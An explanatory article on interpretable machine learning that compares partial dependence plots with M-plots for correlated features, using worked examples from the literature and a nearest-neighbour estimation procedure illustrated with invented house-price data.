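# Marginal and conditional feature effects with correlated inputs: M-plots, nearest neighbours and the Shapley value function

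## Two ways to average over the other features

Partial dependence plots and M-plots show how a predictive model's output varies with one of its inputs. Analysts use them mainly for models such as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, where no single coefficient summarises an input's effect. Both plots average over the remaining inputs, but they differ in which values of those inputs they include in the average. This choice makes no difference if the inputs are independent of one another, but if they are correlated, it can determine whether the curve rises or falls. The same choice arises with Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the model's inputs.

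Such a curve has practical uses. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, point out that if a medical model's predicted risk of a cardiac event falls as patients age, either the model is unreliable or there is a surprising new phenomenon to explain. They add that lenders may have to show regulators that a credit model does not penalise applicants for their age or race. Both cases require a definition of "the effect of age" on the prediction, and that phrase has more than one meaning when the inputs are correlated.

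### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

The inputs of a model are its features, which statisticians call predictors, regressors or covariates. A fitted model is a fixed rule that takes feature values and returns a prediction. This rule is the prediction function, $f(x_1, x_2)$ for two features. In a model of house prices, $x_1$ might be the living area and $x_2$ the number of rooms. The function accepts any pair of numbers, so it will return a price even for an unrealistic house, such as one with ten rooms in 30 square metres.

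Larger houses tend to have more rooms, which is to say that the two features correlate. Take ten invented houses:

| | 2 rooms | 6 rooms | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m² | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 150 m² | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Dividing the four inner counts by ten gives the joint distribution of area and rooms, which is the share of houses with each combination of values. The bottom row gives the marginal distribution of rooms, named after the totals in the table's margin. Ignoring area, half the houses have two rooms and half have six. Each row above it gives the conditional distribution of rooms for houses of one area. Four in five of the 50-square-metre houses have two rooms, compared with one in five of the 150-square-metre houses.

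Suppose the model prices a house, in thousands of euros, at $100 + x_1 + 20x_2$. Its prediction for a house of 50 square metres depends on the number of rooms, so to get a single prediction we have to average over that number. There are two obvious ways to do this.

One way is to keep all ten houses, set every living area to 50 square metres, and average the ten predictions. The ten houses have four rooms on average, so the result is 230. Setting every living area to 150 gives 330. The other way is to average only over the houses that really have the given living area. The five houses of 50 square metres have 2.8 rooms on average, which gives 206, and the five houses of 150 square metres have 5.2, which gives 354. The first way gives a rise of 100 between the two sizes, exactly what the formula adds for 100 more square metres. The second gives a rise of 148. The additional 48 comes from the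 2.4 extra rooms that the larger houses have on average in these data.

### Partial dependence and the M-plot

Overwriting the feature of interest and averaging over everybody else's values gives the partial dependence (PD) function. For a feature $X_1$, with $X_2$ standing for all the other features together,

$$\mathrm{PD}(x_1) = E[f(x_1, X_2)] = \int f(x_1, x_2)\, p(x_2)\, dx_2 .$$

Capital letters denote random quantities and small letters particular values, and $p(x_2)$ is the marginal density of the other features. To estimate the function from a data set of $n$ rows, one picks a grid of values for $x_1$, writes each grid value in turn into all $n$ rows, and averages the $n$ predictions:

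$$\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}(x_1) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_1, x_{i,2}) .$$

Each point of the curve costs a full pass through the data, but the recipe needs nothing from the model beyond its predictions.

The M-plot function restricts the average to cases where the feature of interest really has the value in question:

$$M(x_1) = E[f(X_1, X_2) \mid X_1 = x_1] = \int f(x_1, x_2)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1)\, dx_2 .$$

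Only the weighting inside the integral has changed, from the marginal density $p(x_2)$ to the conditional density $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$. The conditional density is harder to estimate because a real data set may contain no house of exactly 30 square metres. Molnar, in *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, suggests using houses between 28 and 32 square metres instead.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in *Boosting and Additive Trees*, describe PD as the effect of a feature on the prediction after accounting for the average effects of the other features, and the conditional expectation as its effect ignoring those other effects. They also note that the conditional expectation is the best least-squares approximation to $f$ by a function of $x_1$ alone. This is because such a function must give a single number for all cases that share a value of $x_1$, and the number with the smallest average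 squared distance from their predictions is the mean of those predictions. So if we know only the living area of a house, $M(x_1)$ is the best guess at the model's output in the squared-error sense.

If the model is accurate, its M-plot is also roughly the smooth curve one would fit to the raw outcomes plotted against $x_1$, with no model of the other features. Let $Y$ be the outcome that the model predicts, here the actual price, and suppose that $f(x_1, x_2)$ is close to $E[Y \mid X_1 = x_1, X_2 = x_2]$, the average outcome for cases with those feature values. Averaging this over the conditional distribution of $X_2$ given $X_1 = x_1$ gives $E[Y \mid X_1 = x_1]$, the average outcome for cases with that value of $x_1$. Apley and Zhu similarly compare the M-plot to regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ and leaving $X_2$ out.

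Friedman (2001) introduced PD plots in *Greedy function approximation*, the paper that also introduced gradient boosting, a way of building an accurate model out of many small decision trees. A sum of hundreds of trees is unreadable, and the plots were among the paper's tools for interpreting it. Friedman also described the conditional average as an alternative, but rejected it. Where $f$ is a sum of one part that depends on $x_1$ and another that depends on $x_2$, he wanted the plot for $x_1$ to return the $x_1$ part. PD does this up to a constant, but the conditional average in general does not. Plots of the conditional average are now called M-plots, and Grömping (2020) remarks in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* that Friedman was criticising them before they had that name. Apley and Zhu coined the name, and they too presented M-plots largely to argue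 for a third kind of plot.

### When the two curves coincide

If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, knowing the living area gives no information about the rooms, so $p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)$ for every $x_1$. The two integrals are then identical, so PD and the M-plot function agree for any $f$.

Independence of the features is the only condition that guarantees the two averages agree for every prediction function. Hastie and his co-authors write that the two will be the same only if the features are independent, which is a little too strong, because a prediction function that does not use $x_2$ gives the same curve under any weighting of $x_2$.

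Zero correlation does not guarantee that the two averages agree. Let $X_1$ have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and let $X_2 = X_1^2 - 1$. Their correlation is zero, although $X_1$ determines $X_2$. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, PD is the straight line $x_1$, because $X_2$ averages zero, while the M-plot function is the parabola $x_1 + x_1^2 - 1$. Writers on these plots usually speak of "correlated features", but finding that all the correlation coefficients are zero does not show whether the choice of average matters.

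### A muddle of names

The M in "M-plot" stands for "marginal", although the M-plot uses the conditional distribution. Apley and Zhu explain in a footnote that ignoring $X_2$ amounts to working with the joint distribution of $Y$ and $X_1$ after marginalising over $X_2$ (summing it out), which is why people often call such graphs marginal plots. They add that others use the same name for PD plots, presumably because the PD integral runs over the marginal distribution of $X_2$.

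The example in the footnote is gbm, an R package for fitting boosted trees. Its help page, R Documentation's *Marginal plots of fitted gbm objects*, still describes a plot of "the marginal effect of the selected variables" obtained by integrating out the others. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the guide to the equivalent tool in the Python library scikit-learn, also defines PD by marginalising over the other features.

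The term "marginal effect" is even more confusing because it has at least three meanings. Molnar, in *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, uses it for what a PD plot shows. Sokol, in a set of teaching slides called *Marginal Effect (ME)*, uses it for what an M-plot shows, and warns that, despite the name, the calculation uses the conditional distribution. In econometrics, it usually means a derivative, the rate at which the expected outcome changes with one variable while the others are held fixed, and "marginal" is meant as in "marginal cost".

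Biecek and Burzykowski use clearer terms in *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles*. They call the M-plot a local-dependence profile, and in DALEX, the R package they describe, profile type "conditional" produces it, while type "partial" produces PD. Some writers call the M-plot a "conditional PD plot". When "marginal" appears on its own in a paper or manual, the best way to tell what it means is to check in the formula whether the weights on the other features depend on $x_1$.

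### A linear example where the sign flips

Take the prediction function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 + x_1 - 2x_2 ,$$

and let both features be standard normal, jointly normal, with correlation 0.7.

PD fixes $x_1$ and averages over the marginal distribution of $X_2$, which has mean zero. So $\mathrm{PD}(x_1) = 1 + x_1 - 2 \cdot 0 = 1 + x_1$, a line with slope $+1$ regardless of the correlation between the features.

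For the M-plot one needs the mean of $X_2$ among cases with a given $x_1$. With jointly normal features this conditional mean is a straight line in $x_1$ whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of $X_1$, here $0.7/1$. Hence $E[X_2 \mid X_1 = x_1] = 0.7x_1$, and

$$M(x_1) = 1 + x_1 - 2(0.7x_1) = 1 - 0.4x_1 .$$

The slope is $-0.4$. One curve rises, the other falls, and both are exact averages of the same function over the same population.

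At $x_1 = 2$, PD is 3 and the M-plot function is 0.2. PD averages over the marginal distribution of $X_2$, which is symmetric about zero, so half of the $x_2$ values it uses are negative. Among cases with $x_1 = 2$, $X_2$ has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, and only one in forty values is negative. Since the coefficient of $x_2$ is $-2$, these higher values lower the conditional average.

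More generally, if $f$ has coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and the features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the PD slope for $x_1$ is $\beta_1$ and the M-plot slope is $\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2$. With the coefficients above, the M-plot is flat at a correlation of 0.5 and slopes downwards at any higher correlation. The two slopes differ less for the feature whose coefficient is larger in absolute value. For $x_2$, the PD slope is $-2$ and the M-plot slope is $-2 + 0.7 = -1.3$, so both are negative.

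Arthur Charpentier simulated this case in *Some general thoughts on Partial Dependence Plots with correlated covariates*, a post on his blog Freakonometrics. He drew 1,000 pairs of normal features with correlation 0.7, set the outcome to $1 + x_1 - 2x_2$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and fitted two linear regressions. The coefficient of $x_1$ was $+1.02$ in the regression on both features and $-0.44$ in the regression on $x_1$ alone. The PD plot of the full model was close to the line $1 + x$. When he replaced the marginal average with an average over neighbouring values of $x_1$, the curve followed the regression on $x_1$ alone.

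Theory predicts this match, because the M-plot of an accurate model is the regression of the outcome on $x_1$. The small gap between $-0.44$ and the theoretical $-0.4$ comes from sampling variation. In least-squares regression, the $x_1$ coefficient from the short model equals the $x_1$ coefficient from the full model plus the $x_2$ coefficient times the sample slope of $x_2$ on $x_1$. Charpentier's estimates ($1.023$, $-2.032$ and $-0.441$) imply a sample slope of 0.72, while the population value is 0.70, and $1 - 2 \cdot 0.72 = -0.44$. This is omitted variable bias, in which a variable's coefficient absorbs part of the influence of any correlated variable that the analyst leaves out.

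None of this depends on the function being a plain sum. Grömping derives both curves for a model with an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other:

$$f = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2 ,$$

with normal features whose means are 10 and 50 and whose variances are 4 and 25. The PD function for $x_2$ is $210 + 0.5x_2$ at every correlation. The M-plot function is the same line when the correlation is zero, but at a correlation of $0.9$ it becomes $192 - 0.94x_2 + 0.036x_2^2$, and at $-0.9$ it becomes $228 + 1.94x_2 - 0.036x_2^2$. At the average value, $x_2 = 50$, these curves have slopes of $2.66$ and $-1.66$, on either side of the constant $0.5$ of PD. The prediction function is identical in all three cases. Only the population has changed, and the M-plot has changed with it.

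### Which curve is the effect?

In the linear example, raising $x_1$ by one while holding $x_2$ fixed always raises the output by one. Someone with access only to $f$ would therefore readily call $+1$ the effect and $-0.4$ contamination from $x_2$. But someone who knows how the features are correlated, and learns that a new case has a high $x_1$, should expect a lower prediction from the model than before. For them, $-0.4$ is the correct change in the expected prediction per unit of $x_1$.

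In *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”*, a talk on Apley and Zhu's paper, Zhao (2024) distinguishes two problems that people tend to confuse. One is explaining a machine, where $f$ is fixed and its output depends only on its inputs. The other is explaining the real world, where changing one quantity may change others. Molnar makes a similar distinction when he says that PD has a causal interpretation for the model but not necessarily for the world.

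If the question is about the world rather than the model, the answer depends on why the features correlate. Suppose the linear $f$ correctly describes how the outcome is produced and there are no hidden common causes. If $x_2$ is a cause of $x_1$, an outside intervention that raises $x_1$ by one leaves $x_2$ unchanged, and the outcome rises by one, as in the PD plot. If instead $x_1$ is a cause of $x_2$ and accounts for the whole correlation, the same intervention raises $x_2$ by 0.7 and the outcome falls by 0.4, as in the M-plot. The data and the fitted model are the same in both cases. Choosing which curve to call the effect of $x_1$ therefore requires information that neither $f$ nor the joint distribution contains, unless the aim is to explain only the model.

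## What partial dependence plots and M-plots each get wrong

When features are correlated, a partial dependence plot relies on the fitted model's predictions for combinations of feature values that the data hardly contain. An M-plot needs predictions only for ordinary cases, but the effect it shows for one feature includes the effects of other features correlated with it.

### Averaging over combinations that do not occur

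We compute PD at a living area of 30 square metres by setting the area to 30 in every row, including the rows of large houses with ten rooms. The model then predicts the price of a ten-room house of 30 square metres. This is extrapolation, which means evaluating a model at feature combinations with little or no data. Averaging over the marginal distribution makes extrapolation unavoidable, because $p(x_2)$ gives weight to every number of rooms found in any house, while $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ gives weight only to numbers found in houses of that size.

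Such points can make up much of the PD average. For example, if two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, about 95 per cent of real cases with $x_1 = 2$ have an $x_2$ within two conditional standard deviations of the conditional mean. At a correlation of 0.7, 49 per cent of the $x_2$ values that PD averages over at $x_1 = 2$ lie outside that range, and at a correlation of 0.9, 83 per cent do. Even at $x_1 = 0$, in the middle of the data, 38 per cent lie outside the corresponding range when the correlation is 0.9.

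Permutation importance, a popular score for how much a model relies on a feature, has the same problem. It is computed by shuffling the feature's column and measuring how much the predictions worsen. Like PD, this pairs one row's value of the feature with another row's values of everything else. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat an earlier warning that a shuffled data set may contain retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. They also show that a more cautious method, which predicts a feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, can fail. With two uniform features correlated at 0.95, some of the new points still fell outside the range of the data.

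Grömping considers impossible combinations of feature values a less important problem than combinations that make sense but are missing from the training data. A flexible model has little basis for its predictions at these missing combinations.

### How flexible models behave off the data

A linear regression applies one formula everywhere, so if the formula is right, it also holds in regions without data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019, later revised with Zhou), Hooker and Mentch prove that the PD plot of a least-squares linear fit is a straight line whose slope is the fitted coefficient, however correlated the features are. They argue that extrapolation becomes a problem only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible.

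Hooker and Mentch isolated the mechanism in one of their simulations. The outcome is $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so $x_2$ has no influence on it. Both features are uniform between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian copula with a correlation parameter of 0.9 gives them the dependence pattern of two normal variables. Hooker and Mentch drew 200 points, fitted a random forest, and repeated this 100 times. They did the same with neural networks that had 20 hidden nodes.

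Since only $x_1$ matters, the lines of equal prediction should be vertical when $x_1$ is on the horizontal axis. The forest's lines were roughly vertical within the cloud of data but diagonal outside it, where the predictions also depended on $x_2$.

This happens because a decision tree cuts the feature space into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each. A random forest averages many such trees. The corner at $x_1 = 0.9$, $x_2 = 0.1$ has no data, and the true mean outcome there is 0.9. A leaf that covers this point must extend to where there are training cases. If it extends upwards, it includes cases where both features are high, and the tree predicts something near 0.9. If it extends to the left, it includes cases where both are low, and the prediction is near 0.1. The leaves extend in different directions in different trees, so the forest's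 prediction falls in between. Raising $x_2$ from that corner brings the point back to the data and raises the prediction towards 0.9. Averaging over such corners therefore gives $x_2$ a rising PD curve that it should not have and, by the same reasoning, flattens the curve for $x_1$.

The neural networks failed in another way: their predictions varied far more from one fitted network to the next as the distance from the data grew. An analyst who has fitted only one network cannot see this variation in the plot.

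In a larger simulation, with ten features and 2,000 rows, Hooker and Mentch correlated two features and left the other eight independent. Permutation importance for forests and networks ranked the correlated pair above three independent features with the same true coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20 per cent larger. Linear regression kept the correct order. In a variant where the pair had smaller coefficients, more data removed the distortion if the correlation was weak but only reduced it if it was strong.

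The usual accuracy checks do not reveal the problem, because the test cases come from the same regions as the training cases. Grömping compared four models on 2,000 cases simulated from the previous section's interaction function, with a correlation of $-0.9$ between the features. She measured each model's fit to the data ($R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for) and its mean squared distance from the true function over a grid that included the empty corners.

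| Model | $R^2$ on the data | Mean squared error over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with the interaction (the correct form) | 96.2% | 0.04 |
| Linear regression without the interaction | 94.4% | 29.3 |
| Random forest choosing each split from one random feature | 95.3% | 336.4 |
| Random forest choosing each split from both features | 95.3% | 133.4 |

The two forests fit the data equally well, but one had two and a half times the error of the other over the grid. The linear model without the interaction fit the data slightly worse than either forest but was much closer to the truth in the corners. With uncorrelated features, the forests' grid errors fell to 84.1 and 31.9. The larger errors with correlated features distorted the PD plot. The correct PD line for $x_2$ has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, but the first forest's line was almost flat, rising very slightly in the middle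 and declining at both ends.

In all these examples PD is a correct average of $f$, and the forest does make those predictions in the corners. The mistake is to read the curve as a description of the outcome, or of how the model behaves on the data it will be used on. If the new data resemble the old, the model will almost never make the predictions that dominate the average.

### Why trimming the average does not help

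Hooker and Mentch warned that dropping the unsupported predictions from a PD curve could be strongly misleading, because it attributes to $x_1$ changes that are due to $x_2$. A PD curve is the average of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, one per row, each showing how that row's prediction changes as $x_1$ varies and the row's other values stay fixed. The method they considered would keep only the part of each ICE curve where $x_1$ is plausible given the row's other values, and average those parts.

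In the linear example of the previous section, $f = 1 + x_1 - 2x_2$ with a correlation of 0.7, every ICE curve for $x_1$ is a straight line with slope $+1$. If we cut each curve off where $x_1$ is more than two conditional standard deviations from its expected value given $x_2$, the average of the remaining pieces is 1 at $x_1 = 0$ and about 0.24 at $x_1 = 2$. The average falls although every curve rises, because the rows that contribute at $x_1 = 2$ have higher values of $x_2$ than those that contribute at $x_1 = 0$. The M-plot function is 0.2 at $x_1 = 2$, so the trimmed average is nearly an M-plot. Grömping rejects trimming for the same reason.

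### How the M-plot mixes effects

For a linear prediction function it is possible to calculate exactly how much of an M-plot's slope belongs to other features. Let

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_p) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_p x_p .$$

Taking the average given $X_1 = x_1$ leaves the first two terms alone and replaces every other feature by its conditional mean:

$$M(x_1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{p} \beta_j\, E[X_j \mid X_1 = x_1] .$$

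Suppose that each of these conditional means is a straight line in $x_1$ with slope $\delta_j$. This $\delta_j$ is the slope from regressing $X_j$ on $X_1$. The slope of the M-plot is then

$$\beta_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{p} \beta_j \delta_j .$$

The M-plot's slope is the coefficient of $X_1$ plus, for each other feature, that feature's coefficient multiplied by the slope from regressing it on $X_1$. If the conditional means of the other features given $X_1$ are curved, the M-plot is curved too, but the least-squares line through it, weighted by how often each value of $x_1$ occurs, still has this slope. The added terms are the omitted-variable bias from the previous section, extended to any number of features.

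The sum has one term for every other feature, so many weak correlations can matter as much as one strong one. If a model has ten features, each with a coefficient of 1, and the other nine each have a regression slope of only 0.3 on $X_1$, the M-plot's slope is 3.7, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the other features.

If $\beta_1 = 0$, the model does not use $x_1$, but the M-plot still slopes unless the remaining terms cancel. Suppose the house model ignored living area and priced every house at $100 + 20x_2$. The PD plot for area would be flat at 180, but the M-plot would rise from 156 at 50 square metres to 204 at 150, because the larger houses have more rooms.

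The choice of plot matters to a lender who must show that a credit model does not penalise age. If the model uses income and employment history but has no age input, the partial dependence plot for age is flat by construction. The M-plot for age slopes if older applicants receive different scores on average, whatever the cause. The lender could correctly present the flat curve as evidence that the formula ignores age, and a critic could correctly present the sloping one as evidence that age groups receive different scores on average.

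### One tree, two failures

Apley and Zhu built an example in which both plots go wrong on the same model. They drew 200 points uniformly along a segment of the line $x_2 = x_1$ and added independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each coordinate. If the segment runs from 0 to 1, the correlation is about 0.97. The response had no noise at all:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2^2 .$$

The correct curves are therefore a straight line for $x_1$ and a parabola for $x_2$. They fitted a single regression tree to these data, growing it too large and then pruning it to 100 leaves, roughly the best size according to cross-validation. A hundred leaves would normally be far too many for 200 points, but the response had no noise, so there was little to overfit.

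The PD plot for $x_1$ was much too high at small values such as $x_1 \approx 0.2$, because the average there includes points in the empty upper-left corner (low $x_1$, high $x_2$), where the tree substantially overestimated the response. The PD plot for $x_2$ was too low at small values, because the tree underestimated the response in the lower-right corner.

Both errors are what we would expect if the leaves covering the corners take their predictions from training cases with a similar $x_2$. At $(0.2, 0.9)$ the true response is $0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01$, but the training cases with $x_2$ near 0.9 also have $x_1$ near 0.9, and their response is about 1.71. At $(0.9, 0.2)$ the true response is 0.94, while the training cases with $x_2$ near 0.2 have a response of about 0.24. A tree built this way assigns part of the effect of $x_1$ to $x_2$. This barely increases the training error, because the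 two features are nearly equal in the training data.

The M-plots avoided the corners and were also badly wrong. They came out close to each other, although one of the true curves is a line and the other a parabola. A short calculation explains why. Away from the ends of the segment, a case with a given $x_1$ has an $x_2$ that is normal around $x_1$ with variance $0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.005$. For the true function the two M-plots are therefore

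$$M_1(x_1) \approx x_1 + x_1^2 + 0.005, \qquad M_2(x_2) \approx x_2 + x_2^2 .$$

The two M-plots are the same curve apart from a shift of 0.005. Between 0.1 and 0.9, the true effect of each feature rises by 0.8, but each M-plot rises by 1.6, the sum of the two effects. Better data or a better model would not help, because these are the M-plots of the true function.

The PD plot's error depends on the model, but switching to another kind of flexible model did not remove it. In a second example, Apley and Zhu added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the response and fitted a neural network with ten hidden nodes. They repeated this on 50 new data sets. The networks' cross-validated $R^2$ lay between 0.965 and 0.975, around the theoretical limit of 0.972, so they were about as accurate as any model could be on cases like the training data. Yet on many of the 50 data sets the PD curves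 were too inaccurate to be of much use. In both examples their own method, accumulated local effects, came close to the true curves, so the models had captured the true effects near the data.

### What partial dependence gets right

When $f$ is reliable away from the data, PD recovers the parts of an additive function, whatever the correlations. Friedman wanted this property, and the M-plot lacks it. Apley and Zhu argue against using PD but agree that it has this property. PD also works for a product. If $f = g(x_1)h(x_2)$, then $\mathrm{PD}(x_1) = g(x_1)\,E[h(X_2)]$, which has the shape of $g$ whether or not the features are independent.

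The factor $E[h(X_2)]$ can be zero. For $f = x_1x_2$ with standard normal features, both PD curves are flat at zero, although the model depends heavily on both features. The M-plot function for $x_1$ is $\rho x_1^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This curve varies with $x_1$, but its shape depends on the population, and it is also flat at zero when $\rho = 0$. With an interaction this strong, no curve for a single feature describes the function well.

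How reliable $f$ is away from the data depends on how it was obtained. A known formula can be evaluated anywhere. A regression of the correct form is nearly as reliable, as the first row of Grömping's comparison shows. But she notes that when features are strongly correlated, even linear models that differ in the regions without data can fit the data about equally well. For a forest or a neural network, good test results don't show that predictions are reliable in those regions.

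PD also shares a limit with any curve for a correlated feature, including the one Apley and Zhu propose. A reader could take their parabola for $x_2$ to mean that the response would follow it if $x_1$ were held fixed and $x_2$ moved over its whole range. The data support only short steps near the line, and moving $x_2$ that far would leave the region where anyone has observed the response. Apley and Zhu therefore call this reading wrong even for an additive $f$.

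### What the M-plot gets right

The M-plot of an accurate model equals $E[Y \mid X_1 = x_1]$, so it describes the data correctly even when the features are strongly correlated or interact.

The M-plot is also much harder to spoil than PD. Write $e(x_1, x_2)$ for the model's error, the difference between $f(x_1, x_2)$ and the true conditional mean $E[Y \mid X_1 = x_1, X_2 = x_2]$. The M-plot's error at $x_1$ is the average of $e$ over cases that really have that value. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

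$$E\big[(M(X_1) - E[Y \mid X_1])^2\big] \le E\big[e(X_1, X_2)^2\big] .$$

The right-hand side is the part of the model's mean squared error on new cases that does not come from noise in the outcome. A low test error therefore guarantees an accurate M-plot, on average over the values of $x_1$. PD has no such guarantee, because its error is an average of $e$ over combinations of feature values that the test set may not contain.

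But this also means that the M-plot carries little information about the particular model. For the 200 points near the line, again with a segment from 0 to 1, the function $x_1 + x_1^2$ would account for about 98 per cent of the variance of $X_1 + X_2^2$, even though it does not depend on $x_2$. Its M-plots for the two features are almost identical to those of the true function, so they do not reveal that only one of the functions uses $x_2$. PD distinguishes the two functions because its curve for $x_2$ is flat for $x_1 + x_1^2$.

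Grömping objects to M-plots as a way of showing effects, and wrote in 2020 that she knew of no scientific recommendation for using them. She accepts scatter plots of the raw outcomes with a fitted curve, as long as the analyst knows their limits.

### Suppressor variables

Three years later, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) came close to making one in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They examined a range of explanation methods on a suppressor variable, which is a feature that has no statistical association with the outcome but improves the predictions when combined with another feature. For example, a second microphone that records only the background hum contains no speech, but subtracting its signal from the main recording makes the speaker easier to hear.

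In their model the outcome $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature is the outcome plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta_1$, and the second is noise alone, $x_2 = \eta_2$. The two noises are jointly normal with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier predicts $+1$ whenever

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \alpha\left(x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\right)$$

is positive, where $\alpha$ is a positive scaling constant. It uses $x_2$ to estimate the noise in $x_1$ and subtracts the estimate.

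The PD plot for $x_2$ is the line $-\alpha c (s_1/s_2)\, x_2$, which has a nonzero slope whenever the noises correlate, while the M-plot is flat at zero. By the omitted-variable formula, the slope of the M-plot is the coefficient of $x_2$ plus the coefficient of $x_1$ times the regression slope of $x_1$ on $x_2$, which is $-\alpha c s_1/s_2 + \alpha \cdot c s_1/s_2 = 0$. The two terms must cancel because $x_2$ by itself carries no information about $z$. For the same reason, if one plots the correct probability of $z = +1$ in place of $f$, the M-plot for $x_2$ is flat at one half.

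However, the classifier does use the suppressor, $x_2$. In one of their illustrations, Wilming and colleagues set $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$. The weights in $f$ are then $0.70$ for $x_1$ and $-0.71$ for $x_2$, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in absolute value. The best rule based on $x_1$ alone classifies 87 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 97 per cent for the rule that uses both features. Replacing the second sensor's reading with a constant zero would roughly quadruple the classifier's errors, but the M-plot does not show this dependence.

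Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that definition, the M-plot's flat curve for $x_2$ is correct and the PD curve is misleading. They worry about readers who take an explanation as a discovery about the world, such as a pathologist who sees a highlighted region of an image and concludes that it is related to the disease. A sloping curve could indeed lead such a reader to believe, wrongly, that $x_2$ is associated with the outcome.

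Their definition settles the question only for someone who wants to learn about the outcome. An engineer who has to maintain the two sensors needs to know what the classifier depends on, so the PD plot is the right one to use. The definition is only a necessary condition, so it does not justify the M-plot of a feature that the model ignores but that correlates with the outcome. The authors also limit their claim. They studied a linear problem without interactions, repeat Grömping's warning that M-plots can mislead about effects when features interact, and do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome.

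## Estimating the conditional average with nearest neighbours

An M-plot averages predictions over houses of a given area, but a data set may contain no house of exactly that area. If area is a continuous measurement, almost no two houses share a value, so most grid points match no house exactly and the rest usually match just one. Averaging over exact matches would therefore give the predictions for single houses, with gaps in between.

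The solution is to include houses of nearly the right size. *Kernel smoothing methods in the book "The elements of statistical learning"* (Liao, 2019) reproduces the explanation from Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook that a conditional expectation is an average at a single point, which the estimate relaxes to an average over a neighbourhood of that point. This works if the distribution of rooms changes gradually with area, so that houses of 64 or 80 square metres can stand in for houses of 70.

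### The algorithm and its two versions

Nearest-neighbour conditioning defines the neighbourhood by a number of rows, $k$:

1. Choose a grid of values for $x_1$.
2. At the first grid value, compute each row's distance $|x_{i,1} - x_1|$ and rank the rows by it.
3. Keep the $k$ closest rows. Call this set $N_k(x_1)$.
4. Average the model's predictions over these rows.
5. Move to the next grid value and repeat.

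A larger $k$ gives a steadier average but includes rows further from the grid value.

Step 4 can mean two things. The neighbours of 70 square metres have areas such as 64 and 80, so the analyst must decide whether the model receives 70 or the neighbours' own areas. The substituted-value estimate writes the grid value into every neighbour before calling the model:

$$\hat M_{\text{sub}}(x_1) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x_1)} f(x_1, x_{i,2}) .$$

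The observed-row estimate leaves the neighbours as they are:

$$\hat M_{\text{obs}}(x_1) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x_1)} f(x_{i,1}, x_{i,2}) .$$

Both estimate the same M-plot function. They would be identical if the neighbours matched exactly, and for a continuous $f$ the gap between them shrinks as the neighbours get closer.

Apley and Zhu substitute the value in an estimate of the M-plot that they call "crude", which takes neighbours from a small interval around $x_1$. Charpentier's code on Freakonometrics also substitutes. For each of 101 grid values, it writes the value into the $x_1$ column and averages the predictions for the 49 rows, out of 1,000, whose original $x_1$ was closest to that value. In *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, Molnar suggests averaging the predictions of all houses between 28 and 32 square metres, which appears to be an observed-row estimate.

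### Eight houses by hand

We use eight invented houses and the earlier pricing formula, $100 + x_1 + 20x_2$ in thousands of euros, where $x_1$ is the area and $x_2$ is the number of rooms. We estimate the conditional average at 70 square metres with $k = 3$.

| House | Area (m²) | Rooms | Prediction | Distance from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 1 | 152 | 38 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 180 | 30 |
| C | 51 | 3 | 211 | 19 |
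| D | 64 | 2 | 204 | 6 |
| E | 80 | 4 | 260 | 10 |
| F | 100 | 4 | 280 | 30 |
| G | 125 | 5 | 325 | 55 |
| H | 165 | 6 | 385 | 95 |

The three nearest houses are D, E and C. For the substituted-value estimate, we set their areas to 70 and keep their room counts, which gives predictions of 210, 250 and 230, with an average of 230. For the observed-row estimate, we average the predictions already in the table, 204, 260 and 211, and get 225. The second estimate is 5 lower because the neighbours' areas average 65 square metres, 5 below the target, and the formula adds 1 per square metre.

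The same calculation at the smallest and largest areas gives a larger difference:

| Grid value (m²) | Neighbours | Mean area | Mean rooms | Substituted value | Observed rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | A, B, C | 41 | 2 | 172 | 181 |
| 70 | C, D, E | 65 | 3 | 230 | 225 |
| 165 | F, G, H | 130 | 5 | 365 | 330 |

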